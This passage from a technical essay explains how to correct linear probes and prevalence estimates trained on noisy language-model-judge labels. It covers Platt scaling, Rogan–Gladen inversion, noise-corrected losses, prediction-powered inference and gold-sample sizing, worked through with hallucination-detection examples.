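Disagreements are also a good place to look for errors in the training labels. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed the errors in CoLA, the dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, because one autoencoder feature was active on sentences that looked ungrammatical but were labelled "grammatical". They later found that an ordinary logistic probe picked out similar sentences, most of which were ungrammatical. A researcher with a judge-labelled probe could likewise start by checking the held-out examples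 on which the probe most confidently disagrees with the judge.

On the sentences that appeared to be mislabelled, that single feature did better than both the logistic probe and a probe on 128 features. Its overall accuracy was about the same as theirs, so it must have done worse on the correctly labelled sentences. *I Predict Therefore I Am* proposes treating supervised probes as an upper bound on how well autoencoder features can recover a concept. This result complicates that proposal, because a feature may follow the concept better than the probe does on examples where the probe's labels are wrong.

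Kantamneni and colleagues took the vote of three language models as the truth, and it contradicted 25% of CoLA's labels. In an earlier study, the consensus of native English speakers differed from the labels on only 13%. If both figures hold for the whole dataset, the models and the speakers must disagree on at least 12% of the sentences. People should therefore settle disagreements between a probe and its judge, because a vote of language models may introduce about as many errors as it removes.

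## Correcting the weights, and when correction is unnecessary

Whether shrunken weights need correcting depends on what the probe is for. Correction is unnecessary if the probe only ranks examples, or if it is a detector whose threshold was chosen on gold data, because these uses don't depend on the length of w. *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), on picking out gamma rays in telescope data, makes the same point for class-conditional noise. Noisy labels are enough to learn the scores, and "the only difficulty lies in finding the decision threshold".

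The scale matters when someone reads the output as a probability or compares it with a fixed cut-off. If a judge misses 10% of true 1s, it labels any given example 1 with probability at most 0.90. A probe that models the judge accurately therefore never reaches a cut-off of 0.95, even on the clearest example. The judge's errors also distort estimates of how common a behaviour is. For a logistic probe with an unpenalised intercept, the average output over the training examples equals the share that the judge marked 1, so the probe repeats any overcounting.

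Less obviously, the weights also need correcting when a monitor adds up the scores of several probes. Suppose it sums the log-odds from a probe for invented citations and a probe for false claims. If judge errors have shrunk the first probe's weights to 80% of their true size and the second's to 40%, the second probe counts for half as much as it should relative to the first. The sum can then rank examples wrongly even if each probe ranks them correctly. Uneven shrinkage also makes it unreliable to compare the sizes of weights between probes.

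If the judge's errors depend on the input, the ranking itself may be wrong, and no change of scale will repair it. The available corrections, from the cheapest to the most demanding, differ mainly in how they cope with this:

| Correction | What the gold labels supply | Errors depend only on the true label | Errors also depend on the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit slope and intercept | The scale | Corrects the scale | Corrects the scale on average, but the direction stays wrong |
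| Invert the output | α and β | Corrects the probabilities | Needs separate rates for each kind of example |
| Fit the judge's curve | α and β | Corrects scale and direction | Needs separate rates for each kind of example |
| Noise-corrected loss | α and β | Corrects scale and direction | Needs separate rates for each kind of example |
| Subtract the judge's errors | The errors themselves | Corrects scale and direction | Corrects both, given enough gold labels |

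### Refitting two numbers on gold labels

The cheapest correction keeps the probe's direction and refits its scale. Let s = w·x + b be the probe's score. On gold examples from outside the probe's training data, one fits a logistic regression with s as its only input:

P(Y = 1 | x) = σ(a·s + c)

The corrected weights are a·w and the corrected intercept is a·b + c. John Platt proposed this in 1999 for support vector machines, and it is usually called Platt scaling.

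It doesn't require knowing the judge's error rates or what went wrong. The value of *a* is above 1 if the judge's mistakes or a strong penalty made the weights too short, and below 1 if the probe is overconfident because it fitted chance patterns or because the judge replaced gradual probabilities with a sharp cut-off. When the direction is right and the penalty is weak, 1/*a* also roughly estimates the attenuation factor.

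Estimating two numbers doesn't take many labels. With 200 gold examples, equally common classes and normally distributed true log-odds with a variance of 5, the standard error of a is about 14% of its value. If the weights have shrunk to two thirds of their length, a should be 1.5, and the 95% interval would run from about 1.1 to 1.9. That is enough to show that the weights are too short, but not exactly how much too short. If the property is rare, the sample needs to be larger or to over-represent flagged examples, which are then weighted down to compensate.

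The method assumes that the true log-odds are a linear function of the score. It also cannot change the direction. If a probe has learned to over-flag hedged answers, the refitted probabilities will be right on average but too high for hedged answers and too low for plain ones. When someone has already identified such a bias, one more term can help:

P(Y = 1 | x) = σ(a·s + c + d·h)

where h is 1 for a hedged answer and 0 for a plain one. A negative d takes back the extra score that hedging earned from the judge. This does change the ranking, at the cost of one more number to estimate, but it only works for biases that someone has thought to look for.

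### Inverting the output

If the error rates are known, the relation p* = α + Jp can be solved for the true probability:

p = (p* − α) / J

With α = β = 10%, judge-label probabilities of 0.18 and 0.82 become true probabilities of 0.10 and 0.90. Someone who only needs a cut-off can convert the cut-off instead. For example, a cut-off of 0.95 on the true probability becomes 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.86 on the judge-label probability.

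The formula needs an accurate estimate of p*, and a logistic probe's raw output is a poor estimate at the extremes. The probe's curve continues towards 0 and 1 where the judge's curve levels off, so the formula would turn an output of 0.05 into a probability of −0.06. Judge labels are cheap and can fix this. One can sort held-out examples by probe score, divide them into groups of several hundred, and use the share that the judge marked 1 in each group as p*.

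Any remaining error in p* grows by a factor of 1/J. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet's J of 0.53 on TRIVIA+, a 2-point error in p* becomes an error of almost 4 points in p.

Correcting with a single pair of error rates leaves the order of the examples unchanged, but using separate rates for different kinds of example can fix a wrong order. In the earlier example of a judge that over-flags hedged answers, a hedged answer with a true probability of 0.30 had a judge-label probability of 0.495, so it wrongly ranked above a plain answer whose true probability was 0.45 and judge-label probability was 0.455. Correcting with the overall rates (α = 17.5%, β = 5%) gives 0.41 and 0.36, so the order stays wrong. Using an α of 30% for hedged answers and 5% for plain ones recovers the true probabilities, 0.30 and 0.45.

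When inverting a well-estimated p* gives a probability clearly above 1 or below 0, either the error rates are wrong for these data or the errors depend on the input. For example, the judge with the sharp cut-off had α = β = 11.6% and marked 98% of one group as 1, which inverts to a probability of 1.13.

The same formula estimates prevalence when applied to the average of the judge's labels. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for medical tests, and several researchers now use it to correct benchmark scores from a language-model judge. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when the error rates are measured on different data from the data being corrected. Two judges graded answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 for Gemma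 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. The other judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a J of 0.18 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.53 for Qwen's.

Reusing a judge's error rates from one model's answers to correct its labels on another's would therefore give badly wrong results. Fiedler found a case where applying the same correction to both models identified the wrong one as more accurate, with high confidence. In simulations where J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction gave results further from the truth than the raw judge labels did. A probe's error rates should likewise be measured on outputs of the model it monitors.

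### Fitting the judge's curve directly

The first two corrections start from a finished probe. A more thorough one changes the fit, so that the probe no longer has to match the judge's compressed labels with an ordinary logistic curve. With p = σ(w·x + b) and q = α + Jp, each judge-labelled example contributes

Y* log q + (1 − Y*) log(1 − q)

to the log-likelihood, and the fit looks for the w and b that make the total as large as possible. Chatterjee and colleagues take α and β from the gold sample and then hold them fixed, a procedure known as pseudo-likelihood. The gold examples also contribute directly, through the ordinary logistic likelihood of their true labels. When counting errors, the procedure adds ½ to the number of mistakes and 1 to the number of examples, so that a judge with no mistakes on 20 true 1s gets a β of 2.4% instead of zero.

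The effect is easiest to see on a single label. In ordinary logistic regression, a label changes the weights in proportion to Y* − p. If the probe gives an example a probability of 0.99 and the judge marks it 0, the pull on the weights is 0.99, almost the largest possible. In the new likelihood, the pull is

(Y* − q) · J · p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)]

With α = β = 10%, that comes to 0.07. A judge label of 0 on an example that appears certain to be a 1 is most likely a mistake, so it now has little influence.

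If the model is right, this correction recovers both the length and the direction of w. In the earlier example of two yes-or-no activations, it would undo the distortion from class-conditional errors, which changed a ratio of 1:6 into about 1:12.

Chatterjee and colleagues simulated 300 examples, 60 of them gold, with α = 10% and β = 30%. They estimated a weight whose true value was 1, for four different spreads of the inputs:

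| How the weight was estimated | Average estimate | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression on judge labels | 0.37–0.48 | 0.29–0.41 |
| Error rates from gold labels, then the weights | 1.02–1.08 | 0.08–0.15 |
| Rates and weights together, from gold and judge labels | 0.98 | 0.10–0.18 |
| Rates and weights together, from judge labels alone | −1,083 to 916 | Over 5 million |

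The last row shows why the gold sample matters. Only examples whose true label is nearly certain can distinguish judge errors from smaller weights. With 300 examples, the estimated error rates sometimes fell below 0 or rose above 1. Hausman and two co-authors, who proposed the method, used 5,000 examples.

Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, estimate α without gold labels. Because p* is never below α, its lowest value equals α if the data include examples that are certainly true 0s. But the lowest of many noisy estimates tends to be too low, and a logistic probe can't be used to find the minimum of p* because its output approaches 0 whatever α is.

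Hochstedler Webb and Wells (2024), in *Statistical inference for association studies in the presence of binary outcome misclassification*, allow the error rates to depend on measured variables. Their likelihood has two equally high peaks, one for each way of naming the hidden classes, and they choose between them by assuming that J is positive. Maximising the likelihood directly is sensitive to the starting values and numerically difficult even with a modest number of inputs, and a probe has thousands.

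The version with gold labels has not been tested at that scale either. The largest model that Chatterjee and colleagues tried had nine weights, including the intercept. With thousands of activations, the data may be perfectly separable, and then maximizing the new likelihood also sends the weights to infinity unless there is a penalty. The new likelihood can also have several local maxima, so the ordinary probe's weights are a sensible starting point. A compromise is to keep the ordinary probe's direction and fit only the slope a and intercept c in α + J·σ(a·s + c) to held-out judge labels. This is Platt scaling with judge labels, and it needs the gold sample only to estimate the two rates.

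The gold sample should not be too small. In the simulations, the bootstrap interval for one weight averaged 45 wide with 30 gold labels and 2.4 with 60. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest using at least about 50. They also extend the method to errors that depend on the input by dividing the examples into groups, each of which has its own α and β and needs its own gold sample.

### What a correction cannot give back

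Geneticists have corrected logistic weights this way on a much larger scale. *Large scale meta-analysis characterizes genetic architecture for common psoriasis associated variants* (Tsoi, Stuart and colleagues, 2017) combined seven datasets with a survey of customers of the genetic testing company 23andMe, in which 16,120 people said they had psoriasis and 254,909 said they did not. The self-reports correspond to judge labels, and each gene variant corresponds to an activation.

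Known risk variants were less common among the self-reported cases than among patients diagnosed by dermatologists. The researchers estimated from this difference that only 36% of the self-reported cases were real. They assumed that nobody with psoriasis had denied it, which gave a false-positive rate of 3.9%. The self-reports, which act as the judge here, were therefore about 96% accurate, yet the weak-signal formula implies that their errors shrank the weights to 36% of their true size. A variant that really multiplied the odds of psoriasis by 1.28 would have appeared to multiply them by 1.09.

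After correction, the odds ratios for the newly found variants did not differ significantly from those in the other datasets, but the standard errors grew along with the weights. The survey was then as informative as a study of 7,950 people split equally between cases and controls, compared with 22,715 if the labels had been correct. A probe's corrected weights can likewise be the right size on average but much less certain than weights from true labels.

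### A loss that cancels the errors on average

Natarajan, Tewari and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, take another route, which works for almost any classifier. They replace the training loss with one whose average over the judge's possible errors equals the loss on the true label. If ℓ(1) and ℓ(0) are the losses that the probe's output would incur under labels of 1 and 0, the corrected losses are

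judge label 1: [(1 − α) ℓ(1) − β ℓ(0)] / J

judge label 0: [(1 − β) ℓ(0) − α ℓ(1)] / J

We can check this for a true 1 by weighting the first line by 1 − β and the second by β. The ℓ(0) terms cancel, leaving ℓ(1).

For a logistic probe, the formulas simplify to something that fits in one line of code. The corrected loss is the ordinary logistic loss with each judge label replaced by

(Y* − α) / J

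With α = β = 10%, the training labels become 1.125 and −0.125 instead of 1 and 0. The logistic loss stays convex with these labels, so it has no false optima. Not every loss stays convex, but Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2018) show that a simple symmetry condition, which the logistic loss satisfies, is enough for an efficient algorithm. For a least-squares probe, the new labels divide every slope by J.

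These labels have a drawback that the likelihood doesn't share. When the judge wrongly marks a near-certain 1 as 0, the pull on the weights is 0.99 + 0.125, or 1.12, which is more than in ordinary logistic regression. The method relies on the labels of 1.125 on similar examples to cancel this pull, which works when there are many examples per activation. With few, the weights become noisier, and an unpenalised probe can fail completely, because once it predicts every training label correctly, it can lower the loss without limit by scaling up its weights.

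On a synthetic dataset with 40% of labels corrupted, Natarajan and colleagues reached an accuracy of over 88% with their methods. One of these is a weighted logistic regression, which gives the judge's 1s and 0s different weights so that the classifier's decisions are right even if its probabilities are not. The methods assume class-conditional noise with known rates. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls the need for known rates a bottleneck, but it is less of a problem when researchers can check the judge against a gold sample.

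### Subtracting the judge's errors

The remaining approach makes no assumption about why the judge errs. It uses a random gold sample to measure the errors themselves and subtracts them. For an average, such as the share of answers that are hallucinated, the estimate is

(average of Y* over all judge-labelled examples) − (average of Y* − Y over the gold sample)

Angelopoulos and colleagues named this prediction-powered inference in 2023. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that the result is unbiased however biased the judge is, and that extra judge labels reduce its variance. A refined version multiplies the judge's contribution by a number λ, usually between 0 and 1, so that a poor judge has little influence.

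The idea extends to a probe's weights. One adds up the loss on the judge's labels, and corrects it by the average difference that true labels make on the gold sample. For the logistic loss, the best weights then satisfy

average of x(Y* − p) over the judge-labelled data = average of x(Y* − Y) over the gold sample

The equations for an ordinary probe have zero on the right-hand side, as in Hjort's. The corrected probe instead leaves unexplained the part of the judge's labels that the gold sample shows to be error. If the judge over-flags hedged answers, Y* − Y is correlated with hedging in the gold sample, and the corrected probe no longer gives hedging weight because of that error. For a least-squares probe, this means subtracting the slopes for the judge's errors, the same decomposition used earlier to explain how those errors change the probe's direction.

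Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues introduced in 2023, reaches the same goal by changing the labels. If each example had a known chance π of entering the gold sample, the training label becomes

Y* + (Y − Y*)/π for gold examples, and Y* for the rest

With π = 5%, a false positive in the gold sample gets a label of −19 and a missed 1 gets a label of 20. Each represents itself and 19 similar mistakes that nobody checked. The chance of being sampled can differ between examples, so one can over-sample flagged or hedged answers, as long as every example has a nonzero chance.

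This can be noisy with thousands of activations, as labels of −19 and 20 suggest. Suppose there are 4,096 standardised activations and two equally common classes that the best classifier would tell apart with 97.7% accuracy. The covariances between the activations and the true label then form a vector of length 1. A judge that mislabels 10% of examples at random shortens this vector by 0.2. The average of x(Y* − Y) over 500 gold examples, which should correct this bias, has a random error of length about 0.9, so the correction would add more than four times as much noise as the bias it removes.

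The noise is smaller in fewer dimensions. Its length is about 0.06 with 20 inputs instead of 4,096. It therefore makes sense to leave the original probe unchanged and apply the correction to a small second-stage regression on the probe's score, hedging, answer length and a few principal components of the activations. This can correct the direction only within those inputs, but a gold sample of a few hundred is seldom large enough to correct more.

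### What happens when the assumption is wrong

Corrections that assume class-conditional noise can do harm when the noise depends on the input. In the two-feature example, dividing the least-squares weights by J restores the concept's weight to 1 but also raises the false weight on hedging from 0.125 to 0.16.

Corrections that wrongly assumed class-conditional noise also made the bias worse on the food stamp data in *Misclassification In Binary Choice Models*. Estimators that let the errors depend on the inputs did well if they had validation data or an accurate model of the errors. Adding outside information, such as the overall rate of underreporting, made them less sensitive to mistakes in that model. This is a reason to run the tests for input-dependent errors before choosing a correction for a probe.

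TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023) give an example closer to a language-model judge in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*. They used Google's Perspective classifier to label 448,000 news-site comments that people had already rated for toxicity. Perspective was 92% accurate, but it tended to call comments toxic when the writers mentioned their own race or ethnicity. The correlation between its errors and such mentions was only 0.12.

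They then ran a logistic regression of toxicity on the number of likes, these mentions and the interaction of the two. Likes had a small negative effect with Perspective's labels but no detectable effect with human labels. The labels of an accurate judge had produced a spurious effect, and multiplying that weight by a constant to correct for shrinkage would only have made it larger.

Their own correction extends the likelihood described above. It replaces the fixed values of α and β with a second regression, which predicts the judge's label from the true label and the inputs, and it fits both regressions together. They tested it on simulated data with two inputs, 1,000 to 10,000 examples, 100 to 400 gold labels and a classifier that was 72–73% accurate. Of the three corrections they tried for noisy outcomes, only this one converged on the true weights, whether or not the errors were correlated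 with an input. When the errors were correlated, it needed a large dataset to do much better than a regression on the gold labels alone.

One of the methods that fell short used fixed error rates, and it was slightly off even when the errors were random. This is puzzling because TeBlunthuis and colleagues say the two likelihoods are almost identical in that case. Their own method also depends on having the right variables in the second regression, and its confidence intervals were inaccurate when there were few gold labels. They recommend trying the gold labels alone first, which is good advice for a second-stage regression with a handful of inputs, but hardly for a probe on thousands of activations.

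*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), by Chen, Lu and colleagues, compares the two families of correction most directly, though for averages rather than weights. They proved that in large samples the Rogan–Gladen formula always has a larger variance than prediction-powered inference, unless the judge is perfect. In simulations where the judge was right 60% of the time on both classes, the Rogan–Gladen confidence intervals were about ten times as wide as those from the refined version of prediction-powered inference with λ.

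They also used 1,401 comparisons from Chatbot Arena in which people chose between an answer by Claude Opus 4 and one by another model. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46, and 10% of the human choices served as gold labels. For Claude's win rate, the refined version gave 90% intervals 0.27–0.30 wide. The Rogan–Gladen intervals were 0.76–0.96 wide, which makes them almost useless for estimating a number between 0 and 1. Intervals based on the raw judge labels were narrow, but in several cases they never contained the true win rate.

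Modelling the judge's error rates can still work well. Chen, Lu and colleagues also tried a joint likelihood with α, β and the win rate as unknowns, and it did as well as the refined version. The Rogan–Gladen formula does badly because it uses the gold labels only to estimate the error rates, and not to estimate the average directly. The pseudo-likelihood for weights uses the gold labels in both ways, so it should avoid the worst of this problem, but nobody seems to have run the same comparison for weights.

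### How many gold labels a judge can replace

Dorner and colleagues worked out how much any such method can gain when it estimates an average without assumptions about the judge. If ρ is the correlation between the true scores and the judge's scores, unlimited judge labels are worth at most as much as multiplying the number of gold labels by

1 / (1 − ρ²)

Their main theorem shows that ρ² is at most one half when the judge's labels are correct no more often than the evaluated model's answers, which gives the factor-of-two limit mentioned earlier. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, the possible gain was below a factor of two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The limit assumes that people label a uniform random sample and that judging a task is about as hard as doing it.

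The limit applies to measuring a probe's accuracy, with the probe as the evaluated model and each judge label showing whether the judge agrees with it. Suppose the probe is right 92% of the time and the judge 90%, with independent errors. The formula gives a factor of 1.5, so 200 gold labels plus an unlimited number of judge labels are worth about 300 gold labels. The gain is smaller if the probe has learned some of the judge's mistakes.

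The limit also applies to estimating how common a behaviour is. The theorem holds whenever the judge's accuracy is no higher than the share of the more common label. If 5% of answers are hallucinated, the limit applies to every judge that is 95% accurate or less. In general, ρ² is the product of the two attenuation factors, J and PPV + NPV − 1. At GPT-5 mini's prevalence and error rates on TruthfulQA, ρ² is 0.83, so judge labels could multiply the effective size of the gold sample by almost 6. With the same error rates and a prevalence of 5%, they could multiply it by only 1.5.

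The theorem does not cover training a probe. Prediction-powered weights face a similar limit, since with a weak signal the gain for each weight is roughly the same 1/(1 − ρ²). But if the judge's errors are class-conditional, a probe trained on its labels can learn the right direction without gold labels. A researcher who assumes this needs gold labels only to check the assumption and to set the scale.

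### From error rates to a corrected output

Suppose a team has trained a hallucination probe on judge labels and wants to report probabilities. People label a random sample of 400 answers. The judge had flagged 30 of the 300 correct answers, so α is 10%. It had missed 15 of the 100 hallucinated ones, so β is 15% and J is 0.75.

The team sorts held-out answers by the probe's score and puts them in groups of 1,000. In one high-scoring group, the judge marked 70% as hallucinated. The corrected probability is (0.70 − 0.10)/0.75, or 0.80. All three numbers in that calculation are estimates, and their sampling variances combine approximately as

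var(p) = [var(p*) + (1 − p)² var(α) + p² var(β)] / J²

The standard errors are 1.4 points for p*, 1.7 for α and 3.6 for β, which makes 4.3 points for p. A low-scoring group, where the judge marked 16%, works the same way:

| Judge marked as hallucinated | Corrected probability | 95% interval | Largest source of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 0.08 | 0.03–0.13 | α |
| 70% | 0.80 | 0.72–0.88 | β |

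If the team withholds answers with a probability above 0.75, it would release the high-scoring group based on the raw figure of 0.70 and withhold it based on the corrected one, but the interval includes 0.75. More hallucinated answers in the gold sample would narrow the interval, while more judge labels would barely do so.

The two groups differ by 2.5 in the log-odds of a judge label and by 3.8 in the corrected log-odds, so the judge's errors had reduced the slope over this range to about 65% of its true value.

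Before using these figures, the team checks whether the false positives are spread evenly, and finds that 18 of the 30 fall on the 90 correct answers with hedged wording and 12 on the 210 with plain wording. The false-positive rate is therefore 20% for hedged answers and 6% for plain ones, a difference of more than three standard errors. At a score where the judge marks 25% of both kinds as hallucinated, and assuming β is 15% for both, the overall rates give a 0.20 probability of hallucination. The separate rates give 0.08 for hedged answers and 0.24 for plain ones. Because the sample has only 90 correct hedged answers, the interval for the hedged estimate runs from 0 to about 0.20, so the next gold labels should go to hedged answers.
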